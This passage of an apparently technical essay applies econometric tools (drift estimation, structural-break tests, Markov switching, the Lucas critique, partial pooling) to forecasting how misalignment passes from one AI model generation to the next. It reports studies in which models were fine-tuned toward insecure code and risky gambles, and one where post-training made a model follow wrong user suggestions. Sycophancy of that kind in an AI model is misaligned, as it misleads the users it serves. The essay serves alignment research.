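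The method sets the window's width by testing how well different windows forecast the next value, then narrows the window somewhat to reduce the bias from including older or newer slopes. Its confidence intervals also allow for slopes close to 1, where the usual normal approximation fails. This would be valuable for succession maps, because the answer matters most near the boundary between errors that fade and errors that persist.

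The method performed well in simulations with 1,500 observations. In about nine-tenths of the 205 combinations of slope curve and date, the 95% intervals contained the true slope at least 92.5% of the time. The selected windows contained 212 observations on average and ranged from 56 to 433. Even the narrowest would require 57 successive models, which would take 28 years at two generations a year.

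Andrews and Li had 813 months of real data, enough to track how the persistence of US inflation changed. Their estimate of the slope fell from 0.78 in 1983 to 0.12 in 1995, then rose from 0.3 to 0.6 between 2000 and 2008. For exchange rates, the estimated slopes hardly moved and stayed near 1, so the method does not produce change where there is none. A constant slope fitted to the whole inflation series would have missed the swings in persistence, which is perhaps the best argument for a drifting map where the data can support one.

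Allowing for drift widens the intervals even with plenty of data. When the true slope was constant at 0.90, the intervals averaged about 0.085 wide, compared with 0.039 for an analyst who knew that nothing had changed and could use every observation. With five transitions, no sensible window is narrower than the entire history, so the method becomes the pooled regression it was meant to improve on.

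Andrews and Li also restrict the slope to values no greater than 1. This is reasonable for inflation, which rarely explodes for long in the countries they studied, but it rules out compounding misalignment by assumption. The random walk has no such limit, and over a long enough horizon it will almost certainly carry the slope above 1 at some point. Goulet Coulombe regards this as a theoretical worry with little practical relevance, since the random walk serves mainly to smooth estimates within a sample. The worry is more serious for a forecast many AI generations ahead, because much of the predicted danger could come from the random walk itself.

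### Why small drift often comes out as zero

Maximum likelihood estimates the drift variance by choosing the value under which the observed history is most probable. *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (Stock and Watson, 1998) showed that this estimate is often exactly zero even when there is a small true drift. Econometricians call this the pile-up problem because so many estimates pile up at zero.

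The estimated drift variance can be zero even when the map does drift, because a variance cannot be negative. If the data vary slightly less than expected given the true drift, the best-fitting value would be below zero, so the procedure returns zero instead. This is common when the drift is small.

Stock and Watson measured the problem in the simplest drifting model, where the observation is a slowly moving level plus noise:

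$$y_t = \beta_t + u_t, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{t-1} + \frac{\lambda}{T}\,\eta_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of observations, and $u_t$ and $\eta_t$ are random terms with equal variance. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the level drifts over the sample. With $T = 500$ and $\lambda = 5$, the level moves by about 1% of the noise's standard deviation at each step.

In 5,000 such simulated histories, maximum likelihood estimated exactly zero drift 65% of the time when it treated the starting level as an unknown constant, and 35% of the time when it treated that level as random and averaged over its possible values. Doubling the drift to $\lambda = 10$ reduced these figures to 30% and 13%. With no drift they were 96% and 66%, so an estimate of zero is weak evidence that a map is constant.

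We can translate this roughly into AI generations. If predecessors' errors stay around 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, a typical slope change of 0.1 per transition moves the successor's error by 1 point, or half the noise's standard deviation. Over five transitions, that corresponds to $\lambda = 2.5$. Stock and Watson's simulations suggest that the chance of a zero estimate would then be between 81% and 88% for one version and between 47% and 57% for the other. Simulations with 500 observations are an imperfect guide to a history with five, but there is little reason to expect fewer zero estimates from the shorter history.

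Their proposed remedy starts from a test of whether the coefficients are constant. They calculate the median of the test statistic for each amount of drift, then choose the amount whose median matches the statistic from the actual data. The estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, at least in large samples. The method still estimated zero drift about 24% of the time at $\lambda = 5$, but less often than either likelihood method. For larger amounts of drift, it became less efficient than the better of the two likelihood methods.

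In Stock and Watson's analysis of American economic growth, the estimated drift depended heavily on the method. They modelled quarterly growth in output per person from 1947 to 1995 as a drifting trend plus short-run fluctuations. One of two likelihood methods estimated zero drift, which meant trend growth of 1.8% a year throughout. The other gave a slowdown of about 0.2 percentage points between the 1950s and the early 1990s. The largest of the median-unbiased estimates implied a slowdown of about 0.9 points, from 2.25% to 1.36%. None of the tests for drift was significant even at the 10% level. The 195 quarters of data were therefore compatible with either no slowdown or a large one.

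The remedy is also easy to misapply. In *On a Standard Method for Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*, Buncic (2020) found that a widely used model of the interest rate that would keep an economy in balance departed from Stock and Watson's median-unbiased procedure and overstated the drift in one component. Correcting this reduced the estimated ratio of drift to noise from 0.040 to 0.013 for the United States, and to exactly zero for the euro area, Britain and Canada. It also raised the latest US estimate of that rate from about 0.5% to about 1.5%.

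Other procedures can err in the opposite direction. In simulations by Ito and colleagues, the regression method largely avoided the pile-up at zero. But when drift was small relative to noise, its simpler versions overstated how much the coefficients moved, more so with 100 observations than with 250. So neither a flat estimated path nor a wandering one is reliable evidence about a short history, and changes in the size of the noise can make either harder to interpret.

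Succession maps have a further problem that using the median-unbiased method more carefully would not solve. Stock and Watson's theorem still holds when ordinary noise affects later values of the predictor, but not when changes in the coefficients do. This rules out lagged outcomes as predictors whenever there is any drift, and the predictor in a succession map is always a lagged outcome. If the slope drifts upwards, the next generation comes out worse, and that generation is the predecessor in the following transition.

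The Kalman update remains valid under this feedback when $q$ is known and the scores are exact, because the predecessor's error is already on record when its successor appears. The estimate of $q$ has no such guarantee. An analyst can instead assume a value, such as a typical change of 0.1 per generation, but needs evidence for it from outside the short alignment record. The analyst should also show how the forecast changes under other values.

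## The case for separate regimes and breaks

Developers sometimes change a recipe all at once, for example by replacing a post-training method or adopting a new architecture in a single release, and keep the change in every later model. A drifting map with a small drift variance takes several generations to adjust to such a jump. A regime model allows for the jump by fitting a separate line to each regime, or stretch of generations, which also avoids the bias from pooling recipes with different intercepts.

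Economists can test for a structural break (a lasting change from one map to another) at a known date, and developers can do the same because they know when the recipe changed. When the date is unknown, economists can estimate it from the data or assume that unseen regimes come and go with fixed probabilities. As with drifting maps, the AI examples below use invented numbers because there seem to be no published fits.

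### Breaks at known dates

When the date is known, we can fit one line to the transitions before it and another to the transitions after it. Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, set out the tests for whether both sets of observations belong to the same line. For a succession map with a slope and an intercept, the usual statistic is

$$F = \frac{(S - S_1 - S_2)/2}{(S_1 + S_2)/(n-4)}$$

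where $S$ is the sum of squared residuals around the pooled line, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sums around the two separate lines, and $n$ is the number of transitions. A large $F$ means that the second line improves the fit by more than noise would explain.

The two lines have four coefficients, so the test needs at least five transitions, with at least two on each side of the break. With only five transitions, $F$ has to exceed about 200 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 3.6 for twenty transitions.

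Often the new recipe has produced only one model. We can't fit a line to a single transition, but we can test whether the old map could plausibly have produced it. Chow's test then checks whether the new model's error falls within the old map's prediction interval. Suppose five models made with the old recipe have errors of 20, 15, 11, 10 and 8. The four transitions give a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of 2.2, so the old map predicts an error of 7.2 for the sixth model, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 12.2. The interval is approximate because the textbook formula treats the predecessors' errors as fixed. A new recipe could therefore make the sixth model 50% more misaligned than the fifth without the test detecting a change.

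When the history is short, it can help to let only some of the coefficients change, as in the earlier fit with separate intercepts and a shared slope. Casini and Perron (2018) note in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that this can give more precise estimates and more powerful tests.

Testing for a break at a known date can also mislead. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that a significant result may reflect a change at some other date. Their example is a test of whether the US Federal Reserve set interest rates differently under different chairmen. Similarly, a test for a break at the release of a new architecture could pick up a change in data filtering made one version earlier.

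A new recipe may also change only the noise. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, notes that a break in the variance need not affect the forecast itself, though it does affect the forecast interval. According to Casini and Perron, such a break can also badly distort tests for a break in the coefficients. Boldea and Hall recommend setting the significance threshold by bootstrap, which means using the model's own residuals to simulate many histories without a break and seeing how large the test statistic gets by chance.

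### Breaks at estimated dates

An outsider who doesn't know when the recipe changed can search for the date. The standard method, due to Bai and Perron, fits a line to each segment in every possible division of the history and keeps the division with the smallest sum of squared residuals. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) made the search fast. A history of $T$ observations contains at most $T(T+1)/2$ segments, so a computer can fit each segment once and then look for the best combination.

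To decide how many breaks there are, the analyst tests no breaks against one, then one against two, and so on, stopping when another break doesn't significantly improve the fit. Each test adds a chance of a false positive, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level for each test when looking for up to five breaks.

Economists usually require each segment to contain at least 15% of the sample, or about 20 quarters in a history of 131. In a family of six models, 15% is less than one transition, so the effective minimum is two transitions per segment, because a line needs two points. Suppose the sixth model in the earlier example has an error of 12. The search can place a single break after the second transition, which leaves a total squared residual of 4.6, or after the third, which leaves 1.0. It therefore selects the break after the third transition, although the recipe changed just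 before the fifth.

The estimated map for the new regime is also absurd. It has to pass through the transitions from 10 to 8 and from 8 to 12, so its slope is −2, which implies that worse predecessors have better successors. The split would not pass the test, since its $F$ statistic is 6.5, far below the threshold of 200. That threshold should be even higher because the search picked the most favourable date.

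More data would improve the estimates of the slopes and intercepts, but might not identify the exact date of a break. The theory that Casini and Perron review assumes that regimes lengthen in proportion to the sample. The estimated position of a break, as a fraction of the sample, then converges to the true position, but the estimated date can remain a few observations off however long the history becomes. An error of two quarters hardly matters when each regime lasts for decades, so the slopes and intercepts eventually become as precise as they would be with known dates. But in a history of five transitions, an error of two transitions puts two of the five in the wrong regime.

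Casini and Perron report that the usual confidence intervals for the break date contain the true date too rarely when the break is small. When a model uses past outcomes as predictors, as a succession map does, a more reliable method can give an interval that spans the entire sample, even if the break is very large.

A test for one break can also miss a change that later reverses. If a developer tries a new post-training method for two versions and then returns to the old one, the first and third regimes are the same, and a single break describes the history poorly. If such reversals are common, a model that allows regimes to return makes sense.

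### Recurring regimes and Hamilton's filter

In *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, Hamilton (1989) proposed a Markov-switching model, in which the analyst infers the unobserved regime from the series. The regimes follow a Markov chain, so the probability of each regime in the next period depends only on the current regime. Hamilton applied the model to US output after the Second World War and found repeated shifts between growth and contraction that could serve to date recessions.

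An AI developer might similarly alternate between training new base models and giving an existing one more post-training, without telling outsiders which releases are which. Suppose one of these recipes contracts inherited error and the other amplifies it:

$$\text{contracting: } x_{t+1} = 4 + 0.5\,x_t \qquad \text{amplifying: } x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t$$

Both regimes have process noise with a standard deviation of 2, and the tests are exact. A contracting transition is followed by another contracting one with probability 0.8, and an amplifying transition by another amplifying one with probability 0.7. We are 90% sure the last transition was contracting. The current model has an error of 10, and its successor turns out to have an error of 12.

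Hamilton's filter predicts the regime before it uses the new score. The new transition is contracting if the old regime was contracting and continued, or if it was amplifying and ended, so the probability that it is contracting is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The filter then uses the normal distribution to calculate the likelihood of the observed error, 12, under each map. The contracting map predicts 9, which is 3 points too low, while the amplifying map predicts exactly 12. The filter multiplies each regime's predicted probability by its likelihood and rescales the two products so that they sum to 1.

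| | Contracting | Amplifying |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the previous transition | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Predicted probability for the new transition | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Predicted error of the successor | 9 | 12 |
| Likelihood of the observed 12 | 0.065 | 0.199 |
| Probability × likelihood | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Updated probability | 0.49 | 0.51 |

One bad successor raises the probability of amplification from 25% to 51%. If the next generation has an error of 14, the probability rises to 86% by the same calculation. The forecast for the generation after that is a weighted average of the two maps' predictions, 11 and 16.8. The weights, which allow for another possible switch, are 37% and 63%, so the forecast is 14.6.

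*Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) also describes a smoother, which works backwards through the series after the filter has finished. In the example, the probability that the first transition was amplifying rises from 51% to 71% once the second bad result is included.

The filter did well here because we gave it both maps, the size of the noise and the switching probabilities. In practice, we have to estimate these as well. The two products in the table sum to 0.098, which is the likelihood of the observed score under the whole model. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameters that maximise the product of these sums across all transitions, which is the likelihood of the whole history. If each of two regimes has its own slope, intercept and noise, there are eight unknowns, including the two switching probabilities, but a six-model family has only five transitions.

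Long histories can supply enough information to estimate separate regimes. In *Asymptotic properties for weak Markov-switching AR(p) models*, Boubacar Maïnassara, Bra and Rabehasaina (2026) prove that their estimates converge to the true values as the number of observations grows. The proof assumes that the process can always move from any regime to any other, so every regime keeps coming back. They acknowledge that their assumptions cannot be verified in practice.

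### What the identifiability theorems prove

Even unlimited data would not reveal the regimes if two different sets of maps could produce the same data. *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li, 2023) rules this out for a broad class of models in which each value depends on the one before. If two models in this class imply the same joint distribution for a whole sequence of values, then, apart from how the regimes are numbered, they must have the same number of regimes, the same map in each regime, and the same probability for every sequence of regimes.

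The theorem has three main conditions. In each regime, the next value must be normally distributed, with a mean and variance that may depend on the current value. Any two regimes must differ in mean or variance for at least some current values. The functions that give the mean and variance must be analytic, a strong form of smoothness under which a function's values on any short interval determine it everywhere. Straight lines are analytic, so an ordinary succession map with constant, normally distributed noise qualifies.

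The example with two recipes shows why such a result is plausible. If a model has an error of 10, its successors' errors follow a mixture of two bell curves, centred on 9 and 12. If the model's error is 20, the centres are 14 and 24. Someone who knew the exact mixture for every predecessor could separate the curves and trace both lines. The lines cross where the predecessor's error is about 5.7, but this doesn't prevent someone from telling them apart because they differ everywhere else.

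Two later papers extend the result. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues, 2026) allows each value to depend on several earlier ones, as might happen if a developer trained a model on outputs from its last three predecessors. Like the 2023 theorem, its theorem does not require the regimes to follow a Markov chain. *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the switching probabilities depend on the current value. This would fit a developer who changes the recipe because the last model turned out badly.

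These theorems assume that we know the exact distribution of the data. To learn it, we would need endless reruns of the same model family, or one endless history in which the regimes kept recurring. Six released models are a single draw from that distribution. If their predecessors' errors all differ, there are fifteen ways to pass two lines exactly through four of the five transitions and treat the fifth as noise. Identifiability means that unlimited data would determine which maps are right, but it provides no way to choose among these fifteen candidates or to estimate how many more generations we would need.

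### Boldin's check of Hamilton's model

Even 131 observations may be too few to settle on one answer. In *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, Boldin (1996) refitted Hamilton's model to a revised version of the same US output series, from the second quarter of 1952 to the end of 1984. The model has nine parameters: average growth in each of two regimes, two switching probabilities, the size of the noise, and four coefficients for the influence of earlier quarters.

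Programs that maximise a likelihood usually start from a guess and climb until they reach a peak, which may not be the highest one. Boldin found three peaks:

| Solution | Growth in the low regime (% per quarter) | Growth in the high regime (% per quarter) | Chance that the low regime continues | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Hamilton's | −0.31 | 1.14 | 0.75 | −177.73 |
| First alternative | −1.57 | 0.85 | 0.21 | −175.61 |
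| Second alternative | −2.09 | 0.81 | 0.00 | −175.56 |

The solution close to Hamilton's looks like the business cycle, with mild contractions that typically last several quarters. Both alternatives fit better by log-likelihood, but their low regime consists mostly of isolated, very bad quarters. When Boldin extended the data to 1986, the peak near Hamilton's solution disappeared. The two alternatives were still present in data up to 1994.

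Markov-switching models can still work. Boldin found that a simpler version, with no influence from earlier quarters and a minimum of two quarters per regime, identified plausible recessions and held up across different periods, although it fitted less well. Hamilton's 2016 survey reports that a similarly simple model, fitted only to output data, gives nearly the same growth rates and switching probabilities as the official recession dates. The model's published real-time estimates have also tracked those dates well since 2005.

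In both cases, the official dates gave economists an independent way to judge whether a solution made sense. For AI models, the closest equivalent is the developer's record of recipe changes. Without it, an outsider could easily find several sets of regimes that fit a family of models about equally well, and the best-fitting set might not correspond to any real recipe.

### Why the likelihood can grow without limit

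Hamilton's original model gave both regimes the same noise variance. That assumption is questionable for AI, since Fraser and colleagues found that recipes differ in how much their results vary by chance. But if each regime has its own variance, the likelihood may have no maximum.

Suppose one regime contains a single transition. Its map can pass exactly through that point, so the normal density there rises as the regime's noise standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks. The height of a normal curve at its centre is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, which is about 0.4 when $\sigma$ is 1, about 4 when it is 0.1, and about 400 when it is 0.001. The other regime still gives every remaining transition some positive likelihood, so the likelihood of the whole history increases without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero. Boldin describes this problem for regimes with one observation. In a succession map it also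 arises with two, because a line with a free slope and intercept can pass through any two transitions whose predecessors have different errors.

Something similar happened in Boldin's estimates. When the noise and the influence of earlier quarters could both differ between regimes, some searches got stuck at extremely high likelihoods. One began at a log-likelihood of −175.56 and had passed −132 after 200 steps without converging. The low regime's noise was close to zero, and the model fitted a few very bad quarters almost perfectly.

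For economists, a regime with only one transition is a corner case to avoid, because a normal regime contains many quarters. For AI, such regimes may be typical. If each generation has a new recipe, every regime contains one transition, so the correct description of the history makes the likelihood infinite. If an optimiser returns a recipe with almost no process noise, that estimate may simply be a result of this flaw in the likelihood.

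Forcing all the regimes to share the same noise limits the likelihood only if there are few enough regimes. With five transitions, two lines can pass through four of them, and the remaining residual keeps the noise above zero. A third line can pass through the last transition, which makes the likelihood unlimited again. Boldin also mentions a Bayesian adjustment, proposed by Hamilton, that uses prior beliefs to rule out implausible values, but worries that the results may then depend more on the priors than on the data.

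### Recipes that never return

A more basic problem with applying Markov-switching models to AI histories is that developers seldom go back to an old recipe. The estimated probability of leaving a regime is essentially the number of times the process left it divided by the number of chances it had to leave. (When the regimes are hidden, the counts are sums of probabilities.) Suppose the first two of five transitions use an old recipe and the last three use a new one. The process left the old regime on one of two occasions and the new regime on none of two, so the estimated probability of another change is zero, and the model would predict that the developer will use the new recipe forever.

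Hamilton's survey describes an alternative by Chib in which regimes never return. At each step the current regime either continues or ends for good, and a new regime gets new coefficients, perhaps drawn from a distribution centred on the old ones. This is closer to how AI recipes change. But forecasting beyond the next break requires knowing how large breaks tend to be and how long regimes tend to last, and a history with one past break gives only one example of each.

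When the dates of recipe changes are known, a developer can fit a separate regression for each recipe and does not need switching probabilities or a filter to reconstruct the past. But knowing the dates adds no observations, so a recipe used only once still gives one equation for two unknowns, its slope and its intercept. Knowing the dates also doesn't determine what map the next recipe will have. The developer knows what that recipe will contain before training begins, but none of these models uses that information.

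## The case for predicting the map from the recipe

If the recipe determines the map, developers could predict the next recipe's map from what they know about the recipe, perhaps even for a combination of methods that no one has tried.

The simplest version describes each recipe by one recorded feature, $z_t$, such as the share of the training answers that the predecessor wrote. Statisticians call such a feature a covariate. The intercept and slope both depend on it:

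$$a_t = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 z_t, \qquad b_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_t$$

The map changes whenever $z_t$ does, but the four numbers $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_1$, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ stay fixed. Substituting them into the succession map gives an ordinary regression:

$$x_{t+1} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 z_t + \beta_0 x_t + \beta_1 z_t x_t + \text{process noise}$$

The rough slopes from Askin and colleagues' experiments show how this might work: 0.25 for maths problems, 0.66 for broad prompts, and 0.85 for broad prompts with the teacher's full probabilities. If "broad" and "full" are features that equal 1 when the recipe has them and 0 otherwise, then

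$$b = 0.25 + 0.41 \times \text{broad} + 0.19 \times \text{full}$$

This predicts a slope of 0.44 for maths problems with full probabilities, a combination that isn't among the three. It assumes that the two effects add up. Three slopes can't test that assumption, because three coefficients fit them exactly. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the effects of a recipe's ingredients did not simply add up.

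### Lucas's critique

Macroeconomists are familiar with the idea that fitted coefficients change for a reason. In the early 1970s, economists fitted equations to past data and then used them to simulate new policies. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) argued that these simulations were useless as guides to policy, even if the same equations forecast the next few quarters well. The coefficients summarise decisions people made under the old policy. People decide differently under a new policy, so the coefficients change.

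One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. A supplier who sees the price of a product rise can't tell whether demand for that product has risen or all prices have, and only the first is a reason to produce more. Let $r$ be the variance of relative prices and $g$ the variance of the general price level around what suppliers expected. Suppliers then attribute a share $r/(r+g)$ of any surprise to their own market, so the slope of output against unexpected inflation is

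$$\beta\,\frac{r}{r+g}$$

Here $\beta$ depends on technology and tastes, which Lucas expected to be reasonably stable, while $g$ depends on policy. When $r$ and $g$ are equal, the slope is half of $\beta$. If erratic policy then quadruples $g$, the slope falls to a fifth of $\beta$. A regression on data from the calmer period would not predict this drop, however long the period was.

The resulting errors can be large. Lucas calculated that a temporary investment tax credit, in force about one year in six, might have 4.5 times the effect predicted by a model that treated it as permanent. Delays would probably make the difference somewhat smaller.

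Lucas wrote the coefficients as a function $\theta(\lambda)$ of the policy $\lambda$, and said that the task was to estimate that function. Replacing the policy with a training recipe gives the model above. He accepted that letting coefficients drift improves short-term forecasts, but thought that ignoring the systematic causes of drift would lead to large errors over longer periods. Bormetti and Corsi (2022) partly follow his proposal in *A Lucas Critique Compliant SVAR model with Observation-driven Time-varying Parameters*, where coefficients respond to past shocks inferred from the data instead of moving at random. An AI version could revise the map after a surprising generation, but it couldn't adjust for a new recipe until the first model trained with it had been tested.

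The analogy is limited because a training recipe can change a succession map without anyone anticipating anything. Lucas's coefficients change because people anticipate policy, and economic theory suggests what stays fixed when that happens. We have no comparable theory of which relations should stay fixed when a recipe changes, so researchers have to find them by experiment.

### Spread, agreement and the next model's value

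One candidate comes from a small July 2026 project on value dynamics, meaning how a model's values change when AI helps produce and select its training data. The researcher fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to favour either risky gambles or insecure code, then put them through repeated rounds of selection.

In a typical round, the model wrote six candidate answers to each prompt. A judge compared each one with an alternative answer and kept the two it preferred, and the researcher trained the model on those. The researcher then measured the value again on held-out prompts. For gambling, the value was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky option. For code, it was a score from 0 to 1 for how insecure the model's coding habits were, as the model itself described them.

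The forecast uses two measurements. Spread is the standard deviation of the candidates' value scores, and agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. The next value is then approximately

$$\text{pool mean} + \text{spread} \times \text{agreement}$$

where the pool is the set of candidates. Suppose the pool mean is 0.50 and the spread is 0.20. With an agreement of 0.6, the kept answers should average 0.50 + 0.12 = 0.62, and training on them should bring the model's value to about 0.62. With an agreement of −1, the value should fall to 0.30.

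Biologists use a similar rule, the breeder's equation. *Novel models of trait evolution via an expansion of Lande's fitness function* (2026) gives the change in a trait's average over one generation as the selection differential multiplied by heritability. The selection differential is the average after selection minus the average before it, and heritability is the genetic share of the trait's variance. The rule for AI models in effect sets heritability to 1, because the model moves all the way to the average of the kept answers.

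The rule also has no multiplier for how strict the selection is, which may work only because of how many answers this design happens to keep. If scores are normally distributed, the best two of six average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the multiplier would be close to 1 and omitting it makes little difference. Keeping only the best answer would raise that figure to about 1.27, so a recipe with stricter selection would probably need a different formula. (This calculation is not from the project.)

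The rule forecast well within the project. The average of the kept answers predicted the next value with a mean absolute error of 0.081 across 340 rounds, compared with 0.128 when assuming no change. The product of spread and agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers departed from the pool. The researcher predicted a run's final value from first-round measurements alone with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 when assuming no change. The error grew slowly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead.

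The researcher then added noise to the measurement, the selection and the training, and simulated a range of outcomes for each run. The simulated runs changed direction about as often as the real ones and ended about as far apart. The 80% prediction bands contained 89% of the observed final values, so they were slightly too wide.

Two interventions suggest that spread and agreement cause the changes, although the researcher tried each only once. In one run, the value was stuck because the candidates had become too similar. Adding answers from the base model restored the spread, and the value began to move again. In another run, the value had climbed almost to the top of the scale. Replacing the judge with one that always preferred the least risky answer set the agreement to −1 and reversed the climb.

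We can turn the rule into a succession map, although the project did not. Suppose that a share $m$ of the candidates comes from the current model, whose value is $x_t$, and the rest from a fixed model with value $c$. The pool mean is then $m x_t + (1-m)c$, so

$$x_{t+1} = \underbrace{(1-m)\,c + \text{spread} \times \text{agreement}}_{\text{intercept}} + \underbrace{m}_{\text{slope}}\,x_t$$

The slope is the share of candidates that the current model writes, and the judge affects the intercept. With $m = 0.5$, $c = 0.2$ and the first judge from the example, the slope is 0.5, the intercept is 0.22 and the fixed point is 0.44. If the model writes all the candidates, the slope is 1 and the value rises by 0.12 each round until it nears the top of the scale, where the spread has to shrink. Changing $m$ would also change the spread in practice, so the slope and intercept aren't fully separate.

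This is a long way from forecasting successive generations of AI. The loops were short, and each one fine-tuned the same model repeatedly instead of building a successor with new data or a new architecture. The project covered only two values, in models with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

Agreement also drifted during the runs, which caused most of the remaining forecast error. A judge's agreement depends on the candidates it sees, and training changes the candidates. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, this drift raised some values and lowered others, and no one could have predicted which from the first-round measurements.

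The spread among candidates can also change. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2025) analyses an idealised loop in which a model's owner and then the public repeatedly select its outputs. It proves that if some outputs are the favourites of both, all other outputs disappear exponentially fast. Such selection makes candidates more alike, so a forecast that holds the spread at its starting value will tend to overestimate later changes.

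### Partial pooling across model families

Even a good formula has coefficients that someone must estimate, and one family of models provides few transitions. Partial pooling combines a family's own estimate with the average from other families or recipes. If the true slopes vary around that average with standard deviation $\tau$, and the family's own estimate has standard error $s$, the weight on the family's own estimate is

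$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

A large $\tau$ means that other families are a poor guide, so the family's own data get more weight. A large standard error gives those data less weight.

Suppose the average slope is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.2. One family's history gives a slope of 1.1 with a standard error of 0.6. A slope above 1 would mean that errors compound. The weight on the family's own slope is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.36) = 10%, so the combined estimate is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.56. The chance that the slope exceeds 1 is 57% based on the family's data alone and about 1% based on the combined estimate.

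That reassurance depends almost entirely on $\tau$. If $\tau$ were 0.5, the weight would be 41%, the combined estimate would be 0.75, and the chance of a slope above 1 would be about 25%.

A few families reveal very little about $\tau$. The estimated slopes would vary even if all the true slopes were equal, because each has a standard error of 0.6. Their expected variance is 0.36 if $\tau$ is zero and 0.40 if $\tau$ is 0.2. The usual estimate of $\tau^2$ subtracts 0.36 from the observed variance and returns zero if the result is negative. With five families, it would return zero 59% of the time if $\tau$ were zero, 54% of the time if $\tau$ were 0.2, and 33% of the time even if $\tau$ were 0.5. An analyst would need about 650 families before the difference between 0.36 and 0.40 reached two standard errors. (These figures assume normally distributed estimates with known standard errors.)

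Pooling doesn't remove the small-sample bias either. The bias lowers the inheritance estimate for every family with a short history, so the average across families is also too low, and partial pooling would pull each family's estimate towards that average.

Recipe features can make pooling more sensible, because the analyst can pull each family's slope towards the value its features predict instead of towards one average for all families. Then $\tau$ measures only the variation that the features don't explain.

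There is some evidence that different models respond to the same training in similar ways. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, increased one trait at a time from a list of 24 and measured the side effects on the others. With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the side effects in the other models predicted those in a given model with a rank correlation of 0.71. This supports pooling across model families that share a training method. But the study covered only three models, two of them closely related, with one training run for each combination. It also measured shifts in trait levels, which are closer to intercepts than to slopes.

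### More features than generations

A map with $k$ features has $2(k+1)$ coefficients, and a family of six models provides five transitions for estimating them. One feature requires four coefficients, which leaves one spare observation. Two features require six, which is more than the number of transitions. A real recipe has dozens of features, including the mix of data sources, the architecture, the order of the training stages and the settings for each stage.

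Choosing the most promising feature after looking at the data doesn't solve the problem. If an analyst tries 20 irrelevant and independent features, there is a 64% chance that at least one will correlate with the successors' error at the 5% significance level. Relevant features are also hard to tell apart because developers often change them together. If every new version has more data, a larger architecture and longer post-training, a regression can't separate their effects. Developers may also choose a recipe because of the last model's errors, which causes further bias.

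With enough models, recipe features have some predictive value. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded the architecture and training data of 92 open models and used them to predict scores on 12 benchmarks. Adding these features to predictions based on model size and the amount of training data reduced the average error by 3% to 28%. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the error fell from 2.75 to 2.29 percentage points.

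That gain is modest, and it came from far more models than any one family contains. They still described their sample as limited, and it excluded models with any post-training, which is when developers do much of their alignment work. Their results were also mostly correlations, although small training runs largely confirmed two of the patterns, including that models trained on more web text were less truthful.

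Outsiders also often can't see the recipe, because developers don't disclose it. Few developers in the sample had released their full training data, so many features were missing. The researchers found a partial substitute by letting each model generate text without a prompt and classifying it. Where the actual share of web data was known, the share of web-like text correlated with it at 0.92. Measures of writing style worked less well, and there is no obvious substitute for an undisclosed reward signal or a private set of safety examples.

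The effect of a new training method is harder still to predict. According to *Value Drifts* (2025), different algorithms for training on human preferences can produce different values from the same data, so the method belongs among the features. But if no one has used a method before, its feature is zero in every past recipe, and no regression can estimate its coefficient. Hunter and colleagues' results suggest that an older method is an unreliable substitute. In the same model, side effects under supervised fine-tuning had a correlation of only 0.42 with those under GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to a prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. Lucas had the same difficulty with the American investment tax credit of 1962, which he thought might be too new for anyone to assess its effects accurately.

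Even a familiar recipe feature can have unexpected effects outside its past range. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer from a user, and rewarded only correct answers. They varied how often the suggestion was right. When it was right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect on the trained model. When it was right at least 50% of the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion. An analyst with data only from the 10% and 25% recipes would have fitted a flat line and predicted almost no sycophancy at 50%.

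### Measured quantities in place of recipe features

Supporters of recipe-based maps can reply that the maps don't need every feature of the recipe. Many changes to a recipe might affect alignment through the same few quantities, such as spread and agreement, which developers can measure directly.

The sycophancy experiment supports this reply. Soubki and colleagues tracked the trait with the Price equation, which George Price originally derived for natural selection. For a trait that one can score from the prompt and answer alone, it is

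$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $T$ is the average level of the trait, $s$ is an answer's score for it, and $\omega$ is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If training makes high-scoring answers more likely, the average rises, even when the reward doesn't depend on the trait. The covariance is the correlation between $\omega$ and $s$ multiplied by their standard deviations. The correlation is closely related to agreement, the standard deviation of $s$ is closely related to spread, and the standard deviation of $\omega$ measures how strongly training changed the probabilities.

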